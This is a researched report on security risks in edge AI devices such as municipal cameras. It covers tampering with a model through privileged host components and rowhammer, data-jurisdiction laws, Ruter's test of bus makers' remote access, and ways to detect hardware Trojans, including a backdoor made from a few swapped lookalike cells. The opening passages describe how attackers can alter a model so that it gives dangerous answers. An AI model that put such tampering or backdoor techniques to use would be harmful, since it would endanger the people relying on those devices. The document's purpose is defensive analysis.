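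Any component with enough privileges, such as the operating system, firmware, a memory controller or a management processor, can change a model after the usual checks have finished. The weakness covered in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) is therefore more general than a newly discovered fault in a chip. Eclypsium calls it an "integrity gap" in a passage quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host computer that runs the model as the easiest target. The result resembles that of Warnecke and colleagues' hardware Trojan, but the attacker does not have to alter a chip.

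Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. But Eclypsium has a commercial interest in them because it sells protection for AI infrastructure. It had also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups ten months earlier (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

That reply depends on the protections being switched on. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, May 2026) describes how two research teams took over computers through the memory of their NVIDIA graphics cards. The attacks worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default in the computers' start-up settings. An IOMMU limits which parts of memory the graphics card and other components can reach, but it would not stop an attacker who already controls the operating system.

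Independent research confirms that small changes to a model can do great damage. Rowhammer attacks repeatedly access some rows of memory until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability* reports that flipping one bit of one parameter could drastically reduce a model's accuracy on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 card. The researchers did not choose a particular wrong answer for the model to give, so Eclypsium's demonstrations are more worrying.

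The principle behind Eclypsium's two demonstrations also applies to edge devices, although both involved chatbot-style answers and neither used a camera. Press reports identify the test machine only as an NVIDIA platform, and Eclypsium says the problem also affects other companies' hardware. On a Jetson module, the processor and the graphics circuits share one memory, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could probably reach the model. ONEKEY's flaw shows one way to get that control.

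The rowhammer results are weaker evidence of risk to edge devices because they concern GDDR memory on graphics cards, while Jetson modules use LPDDR. Rowhammer is also most useful to an attacker who can already run programs on the victim's machine, for example as another customer of the same cloud server. A town's cameras don't usually run programs for outside customers.

An attacker with full control of the junction camera would have simpler options, such as deleting its alarms or switching it off. Altering the model would make sense mainly for someone who wanted the camera to seem normal while it ignored a certain person or vehicle. The change would normally disappear when the camera restarted and reloaded the original file, so the attacker would need a way to repeat it.

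### More flaws, found faster

AI tools helped researchers find many more software flaws in 2026, and attackers can use the same tools. This matters most for devices that rarely get updates. Suppose researchers publish *r* serious flaws a year in a camera's software, and an update every *T* years fixes all the known ones. The number of known, unfixed flaws then rises from zero to *rT* between updates and averages *rT*/2.

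As a hypothetical example, if 12 flaws are discovered in a camera's firmware each year, a camera updated monthly has an average of 0.5 known, unpatched flaws, and one updated every two years has 12. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the averages rise to 1 and 24, so the same increase adds far more risk to the camera updated less often. NVIDIA issued four Jetson security bulletins in 2025, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson*, so even a yearly update would leave some flaws unpatched for months.

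Fixes can also help attackers, who can often find the original flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. AI can speed up the comparison. In the ONEKEY case, NVIDIA removed the risky commands from a short script and added checks on the settings, changes an expert could easily spot. Once the fix is released, any camera without it has a publicly known flaw.

The same tools can help a camera company search its firmware for flaws before signing it, including suppliers' files that it has no source code for. That would benefit new cameras and those that still get updates. Flaws in the boot code of chips already sold can't be patched, so a town with such cameras can only restrict access to them or replace them. Disconnecting a camera from the internet blocks most remote attacks but slows updates.

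## Does processing data on the device keep it under local control?

A camera that analyses its own video can keep the raw footage on site, since the main reason to send it elsewhere is to have it analysed. But the camera may still have an update service, a cloud account and a support channel. Each gives an outside company a way to access the camera, and governments can give orders to that company.

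### Storage, access and jurisdiction

*Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives* (Bradshaw, 2026) separates three questions that people often merge: where data sits, who can read it, and whom a government can order to produce it. Suppose the junction camera saves its footage on a memory card. The data sits in the town, but a support technician abroad who can log in can also read it. If the technician's employer is headquartered in a third country, a court there may be able to order the employer to fetch the footage. Moving the footage to a server in the town hall would not prevent this if the technician could still log in.

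"Sovereignty" can refer to any of these questions. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper from the law firm CMS, uses a definition from a declaration that EU states adopted in November 2025, which describes data sovereignty as effective protection of Europe's most sensitive data from undue outside interference and from non-European laws. Data localisation is narrower and requires only that certain data stay in a territory. Some chip vendors use "sovereignty" much more broadly, to include the ability to design and manufacture chips. A product labelled "sovereign" may therefore offer little more than a local server.

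### What edge AI protects

Edge AI can greatly reduce the amount of data that leaves a site. The junction camera would send about 43 gigabytes a day if it streamed video at 4 megabits a second, but only 4 megabytes if it sent a 200-byte message for each of 20,000 passing vehicles, less than one ten-thousandth as much. The supplier can't lose, sell or hand over video it never received, even if a court in its home country orders it to.

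But a small amount of data can still be sensitive. If the camera also reads number plates, each record of a plate and time might take 20 bytes. A year of these records would total 146 megabytes, about as much as five minutes of video, but would reveal when thousands of people drive through the junction. Hourly vehicle counts reveal almost nothing about individuals, so the privacy benefit depends on what the camera sends.

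### How data and control leave the camera

The most routine way data leaves the device is through telemetry, the messages that report its temperature, errors and software version to its maker. These are mostly harmless, but a crash report may include a copy of part of the device's memory, possibly including the image a camera was processing.

A cloud account lets the town's staff watch the camera from a phone. The video often passes through the maker's server, and anyone who can reset the account's password may be able to watch too. Remote support can expose the same footage to a technician, even if no copy leaves the camera's storage.

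Updates mainly bring software onto the device, but a new version can start uploading data that the old one did not. The company that signs the firmware can therefore undo a promise that data will stay local.

Retraining the AI model works best with images it got wrong. For the junction camera, these would include images of people lying in the road whom it failed to recognise, which are among the most sensitive it takes. Some companies instead use federated learning, in which each device trains on its own images and sends back only changes to the model's parameters. This exposes less data, but researchers working in laboratory conditions have reconstructed training images from such changes.

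A built-in mobile connection is especially hard for the town to control, because data sent over it never passes through the town's network. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, note that an eSIM, a SIM built into a small chip, can be hard to find. They write that connected vehicles usually collect their position and the state of on-board systems, but could also collect video, sound, nearby Wi-Fi networks and phones' identity numbers.

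Eufy home cameras sent pictures to the cloud even though Anker, the Chinese company that owns the brand, had promised customers that their footage would stay on their own equipment. In November 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore found that his Eufy doorbell uploaded thumbnails to Amazon's cloud, although he had not signed up for cloud storage. Anker said it needed them for previews in phone notifications. The technology news site The Verge then watched live Eufy video in an ordinary media player, which Anker had said was impossible. The known leaks came from the notification previews and a poorly secured web service, not from a hidden component. In January 2025 companies that sold the cameras agreed to pay $450,000 in a settlement with New York's attorney general.

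### Which laws can reach the data?

A government can use these routes by giving orders to the company that runs them. The table lists the main American, Chinese and European laws. Its last column covers the case where a vendor holds neither the device's data nor the keys to decrypt it.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Effect on a vendor without data or keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | Communication and remote computing providers under US jurisdiction | Hand over customer data they possess or control, in any country | Little or nothing to hand over |
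| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Communication and cloud providers, and some others with access to communication equipment | Help collect the communications of foreigners abroad | May apply if the vendor has access to the equipment |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Chinese organisations and citizens | Support and assist state intelligence work | Can apply, because assistance isn't limited to handing over data |
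| China's Data Security Law | Organisations that handle data in China, and some that do so abroad | Cooperate when police or security agencies collect data | Little or nothing to hand over |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU, and some outside it | Send personal data abroad only with a valid legal basis and safeguards | Usually none, but the camera's owner is still bound |
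| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Cloud and similar services | Prevent foreign government access to non-personal data in the EU if it would conflict with EU or national law | None, unless the vendor offers such a service |

Under the CLOUD Act, the U.S. Code requires communication and remote computing providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual gives telephone and email companies as typical communication providers. Remote computing providers store or process data for the public. A company that only sells chips provides neither service, but a camera company that stores its customers' clips is probably covered.

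In an opinion for the German interior ministry that became public in December 2025, legal scholars at the University of Cologne concluded that US courts can order an American parent company to obtain data from its European subsidiary. According to Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026), large American companies control more than 70% of the EU cloud market. A town could therefore buy a European camera and still have its footage stored on an American company's servers.

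Even a company with no American parent can fall under US jurisdiction if it does business there. The Swiss legal site datenrecht repeats the opinion's example of a German IT company that had to face a US lawsuit after serving about 150 US customers. That case was a trademark dispute, so it doesn't follow that US police could demand a European customer's footage from a similar company.

CMS considers the practical risk small. US investigators need a warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the data. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft gave them content from five non-US business customers with data outside the United States, none of them in the EU. Amazon has reported no such disclosures since it began counting them in 2020. But both companies want to reassure customers, and secrecy rules limit what they can publish about intelligence orders.

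The American government has long argued that the CLOUD Act changed little. The U.S. Department of Justice says in *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* that the act restored an established principle and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. Other countries claim similar powers. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to hand over account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud has challenged the decision.

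The dispute over the CLOUD Act continues. EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) describes a 23 November memo instructing American diplomats to defend the law, while France and the EU consider new protections against foreign demands.

Lawyers disagree about how much a cloud provider gains by storing data that only its customer can decrypt. CMS notes that the CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to decrypt data or be able to. The Cologne scholars agree that the duty to disclose would probably not apply, but they warn that American procedure also requires companies to preserve evidence for future cases, so a provider that often receives disclosure demands and locks itself out of the data could face fines or criminal penalties. This warning applies less to edge AI, because a camera maker that never receives the footage has no footage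 to preserve.

A vendor that doesn't hold the data on a device may still be able to change how the device works. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. No appeals court decided whether the government could force Apple to write and sign the software.

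Section 702, an American intelligence law, may reach vendors that the CLOUD Act does not. In 2024 Congress expanded it to cover service providers with access to equipment that people use, or could use, to transmit or store communications. A company with remote access to the junction camera could arguably fit that description even if it stores no footage. According to datenrecht, a later correction narrowed the definition, but its exact scope is classified. The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until 20 April 2026, so buyers need to check the current version.

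Under Executive Order 12333, US agencies can also collect data abroad without a provider's help, by exploiting security flaws. Choosing a European vendor does not protect against this if the camera's firmware is insecure.

China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, so a vendor that holds no footage but has a working update key could still be useful to an agency. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, writing for Huawei in 2018, argued that the law doesn't allow agencies to order backdoors in telecoms equipment and doesn't cover Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling noted in 2019 that the law has no explicit geographical limit and could apply abroad. The law's exact wording may matter less than a company's chance of resisting an order. Chinese companies have no protection comparable to the independent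 court in which Apple could publicly fight the FBI.

The Data Security Law also restricts disclosure to foreign authorities. If a Chinese vendor stores the town's footage in China, it needs official approval before giving the footage to a foreign court or police force. The town's own police might have to wait for that approval, while Chinese agencies can demand the footage directly.

In Europe, the GDPR and the Data Act restrict what companies may give to foreign governments. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although other grounds for a transfer may apply. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) describes a conflict between this rule and the American CLOUD Act. A cloud company could break American law by refusing an order or European law by obeying it.

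The CLOUD Act's procedure for such conflicts applies only to countries that have a data-access agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, but the EU does not. A provider with European data would have to ask the court to weigh European law under general legal principles, and CMS knows of no cloud provider that has tried.

The GDPR's transfer rules can apply to data stored on a European server if staff outside Europe can read it. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China access European users' data without adequate safeguards. A camera maker with a support team outside Europe could face the same problem.

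Many companies send personal data to the United States under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework is in danger because the court has ruled that the Federal Trade Commission is not allowed to be independent. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides still consider it valid. Three lawyers cited in Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* think that organisations can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully, since a theoretical risk of American access doesn't by itself make a provider unreliable.

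The Data Act protects non-personal data, such as traffic counts. Since September 2025 it has also required cloud providers to publish which country has jurisdiction over the infrastructure behind each service, so the town can start by checking that information. CMS describes a proposed EU law that would go further by grading cloud and AI services on four levels according to the risk of foreign control.

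### The Ruter bus test

In August 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested how much access bus makers have to their vehicles. It took two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL, into a mine in Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside signals. The project was called Lion Cage, according to Bus-News.

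Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. But Yutong could access the battery and power controls on its bus through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable, even though the video stayed on board.

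Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter's summary describes access that might allow this, but it doesn't describe a trial in which anyone turned off a bus remotely. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's explanation that the communication unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. Yutong also said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong's account conflicts with Ruter's finding, because an electric bus can't drive without its battery and power supply. Ruter's short public summary lacks the technical detail outsiders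 would need to settle the matter.

Yutong added that it keeps European vehicle data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt. European, American and Chinese authorities could therefore all have some claim on the data, since it is stored in Germany, on an American company's equipment, and controlled by a Chinese manufacturer.

The test is weak evidence about Chinese buses as a group. VDL's bus could not receive remote updates, and ScandAsia notes that any software change required a physical connection. But VDL's bus was also three years older than the Chinese one, and Ruter tested only one bus from each maker, so it could not separate the effect of nationality from that of age. Sustainable Bus notes that a new Mercedes bus also accepts remote updates. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that a Danish review found no documented security gap specific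 to Chinese buses.

Ruter responded by tightening its purchasing requirements and developing firewalls for the buses. It said it could easily isolate the Yutong bus because all outside communication with critical systems passes through one point. It also planned to delay incoming signals so it could examine updates before they reached the bus.

A year later, Breivik and Tjomsland warned against treating this as a simple fix. Tjomsland worked on the Lion Cage project. They write that the tests did not demonstrate removing the SIM card, that disconnecting the communication unit was only a proposal, and that further tests are planned for autumn 2026. Modern vehicles also receive Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals. The manufacturer encrypts its updates, so Ruter may be able to delay an update without being able to tell what it does.

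Ruter's fleet of 1,401 buses already includes 305 Chinese ones, and another 76 are on order for Oslo, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. For these vehicles, technical limits on access matter more than the choice of future suppliers.

### Does the chip designer's nationality matter?

Axelera AI's *The Hidden Third Dimension of Edge AI* argues that buyers should consider where their AI infrastructure comes from, as well as its performance and cost. Axelera is a Dutch chip designer, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Axelera correctly warns that processing data locally may not satisfy data rules if telemetry, updates or support pass through foreign systems. But whether they do depends mostly on who runs the camera's software and services, and much less on who designed its chip.

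Suppose one camera has an American chip, runs firmware from a local company and never connects to an outside network. Another has a European chip, Axelera's Metis, but uploads clips to an American cloud. The second camera gives an American company far more access to its data, because a chip designer ordinarily cannot read a camera's footage unless a connection or service provides access.

The designer's nationality can still affect who can access the data. A government could press a designer to hide a weakness in its closed firmware or development tools, or to delay a fix. But an attacker would need a way to reach the device, and keeping the device offline can make that much harder.

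A designer's nationality matters more directly for supply. Its government can restrict exports of chips, software and technical support, even if the designer has never had access to a customer's data. But choosing a European designer doesn't remove the influence of other governments. TSMC makes Metis in Taiwan, and US export rules can cover some foreign-made chips if their production relies on American technology. Foreign ownership can add to the supply risk, as the dispute over Dutch-based, Chinese-owned Nexperia showed.

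Axelera also recommends RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor executes. Any company can design a RISC-V processor without buying a licence for the instruction set, which reduces dependence on one licensor. However, a particular chip's design can still be secret, and a foundry still has to make the chip. Axelera says complete independence is unrealistic for most organisations and many countries.

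### What a buyer can check

The town can connect a camera to a test network and record its outgoing traffic for several weeks. The recording should cover normal operation, alarms, a restart, a remote support session and an update. Staff can then compare the destinations with the maker's documentation and block those the camera doesn't need. If the camera uploads a large amount of data with cloud storage switched off, the town should investigate.

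Encryption usually hides the contents of traffic, so the town would see where data went and how much was sent, but not what it was. If the destination address belongs to Amazon, the town may not be able to tell which company controls the data there. Small leaks can also be hard to spot among legitimate traffic. A numerical description of a face might take only 512 bytes (128 values of 4 bytes each), which would easily fit in a status message.

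A short recording can also miss rare uploads. If a camera sends a hidden upload at random times, on average once every *D* days, the chance of seeing none in *T* days is:

e^(−T/D)

If a device uploads data at random times, on average once every 30 days, a two-week recording of its network traffic has about a 63% chance of containing no uploads. A 90-day recording reduces that chance to about 5%. Even the longer recording wouldn't help if the device uploaded data only after detecting a particular face or receiving a command from its maker.

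Recording the town's network traffic also misses anything the camera sends through its own mobile modem. The town can ask a laboratory to check for radio signals while the camera runs in a shielded room, much as Ruter used a mine. But a modem may not transmit during the test, so the laboratory should also look for radio chips and antennas on the board, although an engineer may not recognise an eSIM built into another component.

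The town can test whether the camera works locally by running it without any connection for a month. Staff should check that it still recognises people, raises alarms on site and restarts without contacting an activation server. Some cameras store messages while offline and send them later, so staff should also record what happens when they reconnect the camera. A one-month test would miss a licence that expires after a year, so they could also move the camera's clock forward, if it allows this.

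If the camera passes and has no other radio, the town could keep it permanently on a closed network. Staff would then have to check each update and bring it in by hand. A camera that stays connected needs new recordings after each update, because the maker may have added a new destination or kind of upload.

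## Can testing or inspection show that a chip was altered?

Recording a camera's network traffic won't reveal a malicious circuit that stays inactive until it is triggered. To find one, engineers can check the design before manufacture, test the finished chip with chosen inputs, compare its power use or timing with those of a trusted chip, or take images of its circuits. Comparing microscope images with the chip's layout gives the most direct evidence, and researchers have found 37 of 40 small changes in four chips this way. But the method destroys the chip, and few buyers of edge AI hardware have the layout.

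| Method | What it needs | What it destroys | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the design | Source code, netlist or layout | Nothing | Any change made after the check |
| Functional tests | A working chip and the correct outputs | Nothing | Trojans whose trigger doesn't fire during the test |
| Comparing power or timing | A trusted chip or measurement | Nothing | Trojans with effects smaller than the normal variation between chips |
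| Electron-microscope images | The layout and a specialised laboratory | The chip | Swaps between cells that look alike |
| X-ray, infrared or magnetic images | Special equipment and usually a reference | Sometimes the package | Most changes to a few cells |

### Checking the design before manufacture

Design teams simulate a circuit to see how it would respond to chosen inputs. They also use formal verification, in which a program proves that the circuit has a certain property for every possible input. A proof can cover even a trigger that no test would hit, but it only covers properties that engineers thought to check. For example, proving that user programs can't read a secret key doesn't rule out a Trojan that changes an AI model's scores.

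*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models can help with this work by listing what needs protection, suggesting attacks and writing tests. The researchers tried the approach on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, and examined the block that forwards configuration commands to other parts of the accelerator. In simulation, the block forwarded 30 of 31 commands without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining command went to an unused address.

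This was an ordinary design weakness, not a Trojan, and it may be harmless if the rest of the chip blocks unauthorised commands first. Hasan and colleagues did not measure how many Trojans their approach would catch. They also warn that engineers need to confirm a language model's findings by simulation or proof.

Other programs search a netlist for suspicious circuits, but their accuracy figures can be misleading. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) lists one such method with 96% accuracy and a false-negative rate of 58%. Because clean parts far outnumber malicious ones, a program can classify nearly everything correctly and still miss most of the malicious parts.

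Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room for a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest in which 23 designers in four teams defended 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

A design check helps most against a dishonest supplier of licensed circuits or a compromised design tool. It can't detect changes made after the layout leaves the design team, so the finished chip needs its own checks.

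### Testing the finished chip

Functional tests compare a chip's outputs with the correct ones. They are cheap enough to run on every chip, so they can catch a Trojan an attacker has put in only a few. They also don't require the chip's layout, which makes them one of the few checks a camera company can do itself.

Tests can miss a Trojan because they may never trigger it. Random inputs would almost never match a trigger pattern of 64 signals, and some triggers don't depend on inputs at all. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) mentions Trojans that respond only to a particular temperature, supply voltage or clock frequency. A test at room temperature could miss a Trojan that activates in an outdoor camera on a frosty night.

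Functional tests are much better at finding Trojans that act often. Comparing an accelerator's outputs with those of a software version would have exposed every FINN-Tro variant, for example, but it would probably miss HAMLOCK unless a test image happened to contain the attacker's square.

### Comparing power and timing

A Trojan can affect a chip's power use or timing before its trigger fires. The trigger circuit has to monitor some signals, which uses a little power, and connecting it to a wire can slow the signal on that wire. Engineers can run the same inputs on a suspect chip and on a chip known to be unaltered, called a golden reference, and look for differences in power use or timing.

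The differences a Trojan causes have to stand out from normal variation between chips. In Perez and Pagliarini's test chip, that variation was large enough to hide many Trojans. Measuring a small area can help. If a Trojan adds 0.1% to a chip's total power but sits in a region that uses 1% of that total, it raises the region's power by 10%.

A trustworthy reference chip is also hard to find, because every chip from a suspect foundry is suspect. Ashok and colleagues propose measuring many chips, sorting them into groups with similar measurements, and taking apart one chip from each group. If 1,000 chips formed a group of 990 and a group of 10, a laboratory would need to destroy only two. If the foundry had altered all 1,000, they might form a single group, but taking one apart could still reveal the Trojan.

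This method depends on measurements sensitive enough to separate altered chips from clean ones, and on the laboratory recognising a Trojan when it takes a chip apart.

### Finding 40 changes among 3.4 million cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes the most thorough public test of microscope inspection. The test used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. One team hid changes and another looked for them.

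According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers could not alter chips that a foundry had already made, so they altered the layout files instead. This created the same mismatch between chip and layout as a real Trojan would. The team searching for the changes did not know where they were.

Each chip had ten changes. Four imitated added logic by showing a filler cell, which only fills a gap, in the layout where the chip contained a working cell. In the other six, one working cell replaced another of the same size. An early slide in the team's presentation reverses these numbers, but the presentation's results and the record of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, both give four and six.

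To see the cells, the team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched thousands of overlapping images together, lined them up with the layout and cut out a picture of each cell. It then made two comparisons:

- **Added cells.** Working cells contain vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright spots, so the software looked for vias where the layout showed filler.
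- **Replaced cells.** The software compared each cell with another that had the same label in the layout. A mismatch suggested that one of them was not what the layout said.

The presentation by Puschner and colleagues gives these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
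| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The software raised 517 false alarms in total, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row.

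These results are encouraging for small chips, but a large SoC would take much more work. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, imaging 100 mm² of logic would take about five months on one microscope and produce about 37,000 false alarms. Faster microscopes and cleaner rooms would reduce both figures. The hours in the table don't include preparing the chip or checking the alarms by hand.

Six replaced cells are too few to give a reliable detection rate for 28 nm. Missing three of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The team also chose the changes at random, whereas a real attacker could choose cells that are hard to tell apart.

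Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the original layout was clean, so their method would not find a Trojan that a circuit supplier had already put in it. They photographed only the layer that contains the cells, so they could miss a change confined to the wiring above.

### Cells that look identical

The Bochum researchers hoped that better microscopes and machine learning would reveal the changes they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, reexamined the same images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the misses.

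They devised a score for how alike two types of cell look. For each type, they lined up 50 examples and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise from individual pictures. They then laid one averaged cell over another and calculated:

similarity = matching vias ÷ total vias in both cells

If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical, and 0 means no vias match. The researchers compared only cells of the same width with different functions, because those swaps would fit in the layout and change what the chip does.

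| Node | Average similarity | Pairs that score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.5 | 5 |

Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm consist of an inverter, which flips a signal between 0 and 1, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth consists of an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which always give opposite outputs. Swapping the cells in any pair reverses a signal without leaving a trace in the images.

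A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. Imaging the lowest metal layer might distinguish some similar cells, but probably not XOR from XNOR. Other microscope techniques can show how manufacturers have treated the silicon to change its electrical behaviour, which could distinguish some of the pairs. Dorschel and colleagues expect such images to be expensive and difficult to produce for a whole chip.

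Dorschel and colleagues applied their via comparison to the 24 replaced cells from the original test and found all of them, including the six at 28 nm. The three misses in the original test were therefore due to the software rather than to identical cells, since the original images contained enough information to find every replaced cell.

The new method also cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. At 40 nm they rose from 11 to 16. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The older method did better at 65 nm because it compared the whole appearance of each cell, and the researchers recommend using both methods.

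### A backdoor made of two or three swapped cells

Dorschel and colleagues used lookalike cells to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Ibex checks whether a program has permission before letting it use protected memory or settings. Replacing three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, made this check always succeed. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot.

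The swaps required no new wiring because the connections of the old and new cells line up exactly. The researchers confirmed in simulation that the altered designs worked but never had the chips made. They could still judge how the chips would look because the designs used the same cell libraries as the chips imaged earlier.

This backdoor is hard to see but easy to notice in use, because it is always active. A test program that tried to read protected memory without permission would succeed, which should alert the tester. The researchers acknowledge that a version with a hidden trigger would need many more swapped cells. An inspector would then have more chances to find a swapped cell, unless every swap used an identical pair.

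### Designing chips for easier inspection

A chip company can remove most of the problem by not using the lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm. The processor's area grew by 0.013%, and timing and power changed by less than 0.05%.

An attacker at the foundry could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but only in place of a cell that looks different, so a laboratory could find the substitution. Without this precaution, the laboratory would need another way to check every cell of those nine types, which total about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm test chip.

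The company needs to assess each cell library only once, and can do so without taking a chip apart if the foundry provides the via positions. Dorschel and colleagues want foundries to give each type of cell its own via pattern in future libraries. They recommend protecting the layout file first, with signatures, access controls and a log of changes, because this makes tampering harder.

All of these measures depend on the chip company or foundry. A camera company that buys a finished module can ask whether its supplier took them, but it can't add them later.

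### How many chips would a laboratory have to destroy?

Microscope inspection covers only the chips that a laboratory destroys, so the result depends on how many of the others an attacker altered. Suppose a share *f* of a large batch contains a Trojan. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is clean is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* chips are all clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore:

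1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, destroying ten gives a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The number needed for a 95% chance rises quickly as the share falls:

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Puschner and colleagues spent 40 hours on imaging and computing for their 28 nm chip. At that rate, examining 299 chips with one microscope would take more than 16 months. The formula also assumes that the laboratory never misses a Trojan. If it detected only half of them, it would have to destroy 598 chips.

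Small buyers are even worse off. If a town bought 100 cameras and one contained an altered chip, the town would have to destroy 95 cameras to have a 95% chance of finding the altered one.

The attacker's method determines which row of the table applies. A foundry prints every chip of a given design from the same set of masks, so a change to the layout normally affects all of them, and inspecting one chip thoroughly could reveal it. Ashok and colleagues point out that a foundry could make a second set of masks and alter only part of a batch. This would cost more, but it might be worthwhile for an attack on a bank or an army. Someone who swaps chips during module assembly or shipping can also target a few devices, without paying for new masks.

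### Looking inside without destroying the chip

A reliable non-destructive method would avoid the sampling problem, because a laboratory could inspect every chip and still use it afterward. X-ray, infrared and magnetic imaging can all show some of a chip's interior, but each has important limits.

**X-rays.** Laboratories routinely use X-rays to inspect chip packages. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined scans of NVIDIA's Tesla P100, a data-centre processor, with details as small as 0.7 micrometres. The scans did not clearly show some of the fine wiring that connects parts of the package. The average cell on Puschner and colleagues' 28 nm chip was only about 0.8 micrometres across, so it would appear as little more than a dot in such a scan.

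Yahyaei and colleagues suggest designing packages so that X-rays can show their parts clearly, with features two to three times larger than the smallest detail the X-ray machine can resolve. They tested the idea in about 40 simulations of a faulty solder connection, not on Trojans. X-rays are better suited to finding an extra chip in a package than a swapped cell inside a chip.

Much finer X-ray images are possible. *Nanolaminography dataset*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, describes a non-destructive method that shows details below 20 nm over large volumes. *X-ray Tomography of a Data Processing Chip at 4 nm Resolution* (Diaz, 2024) provides data at an even finer scale. But Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods detailed enough to check chips need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, which makes them impractical for routine checks of camera chips.

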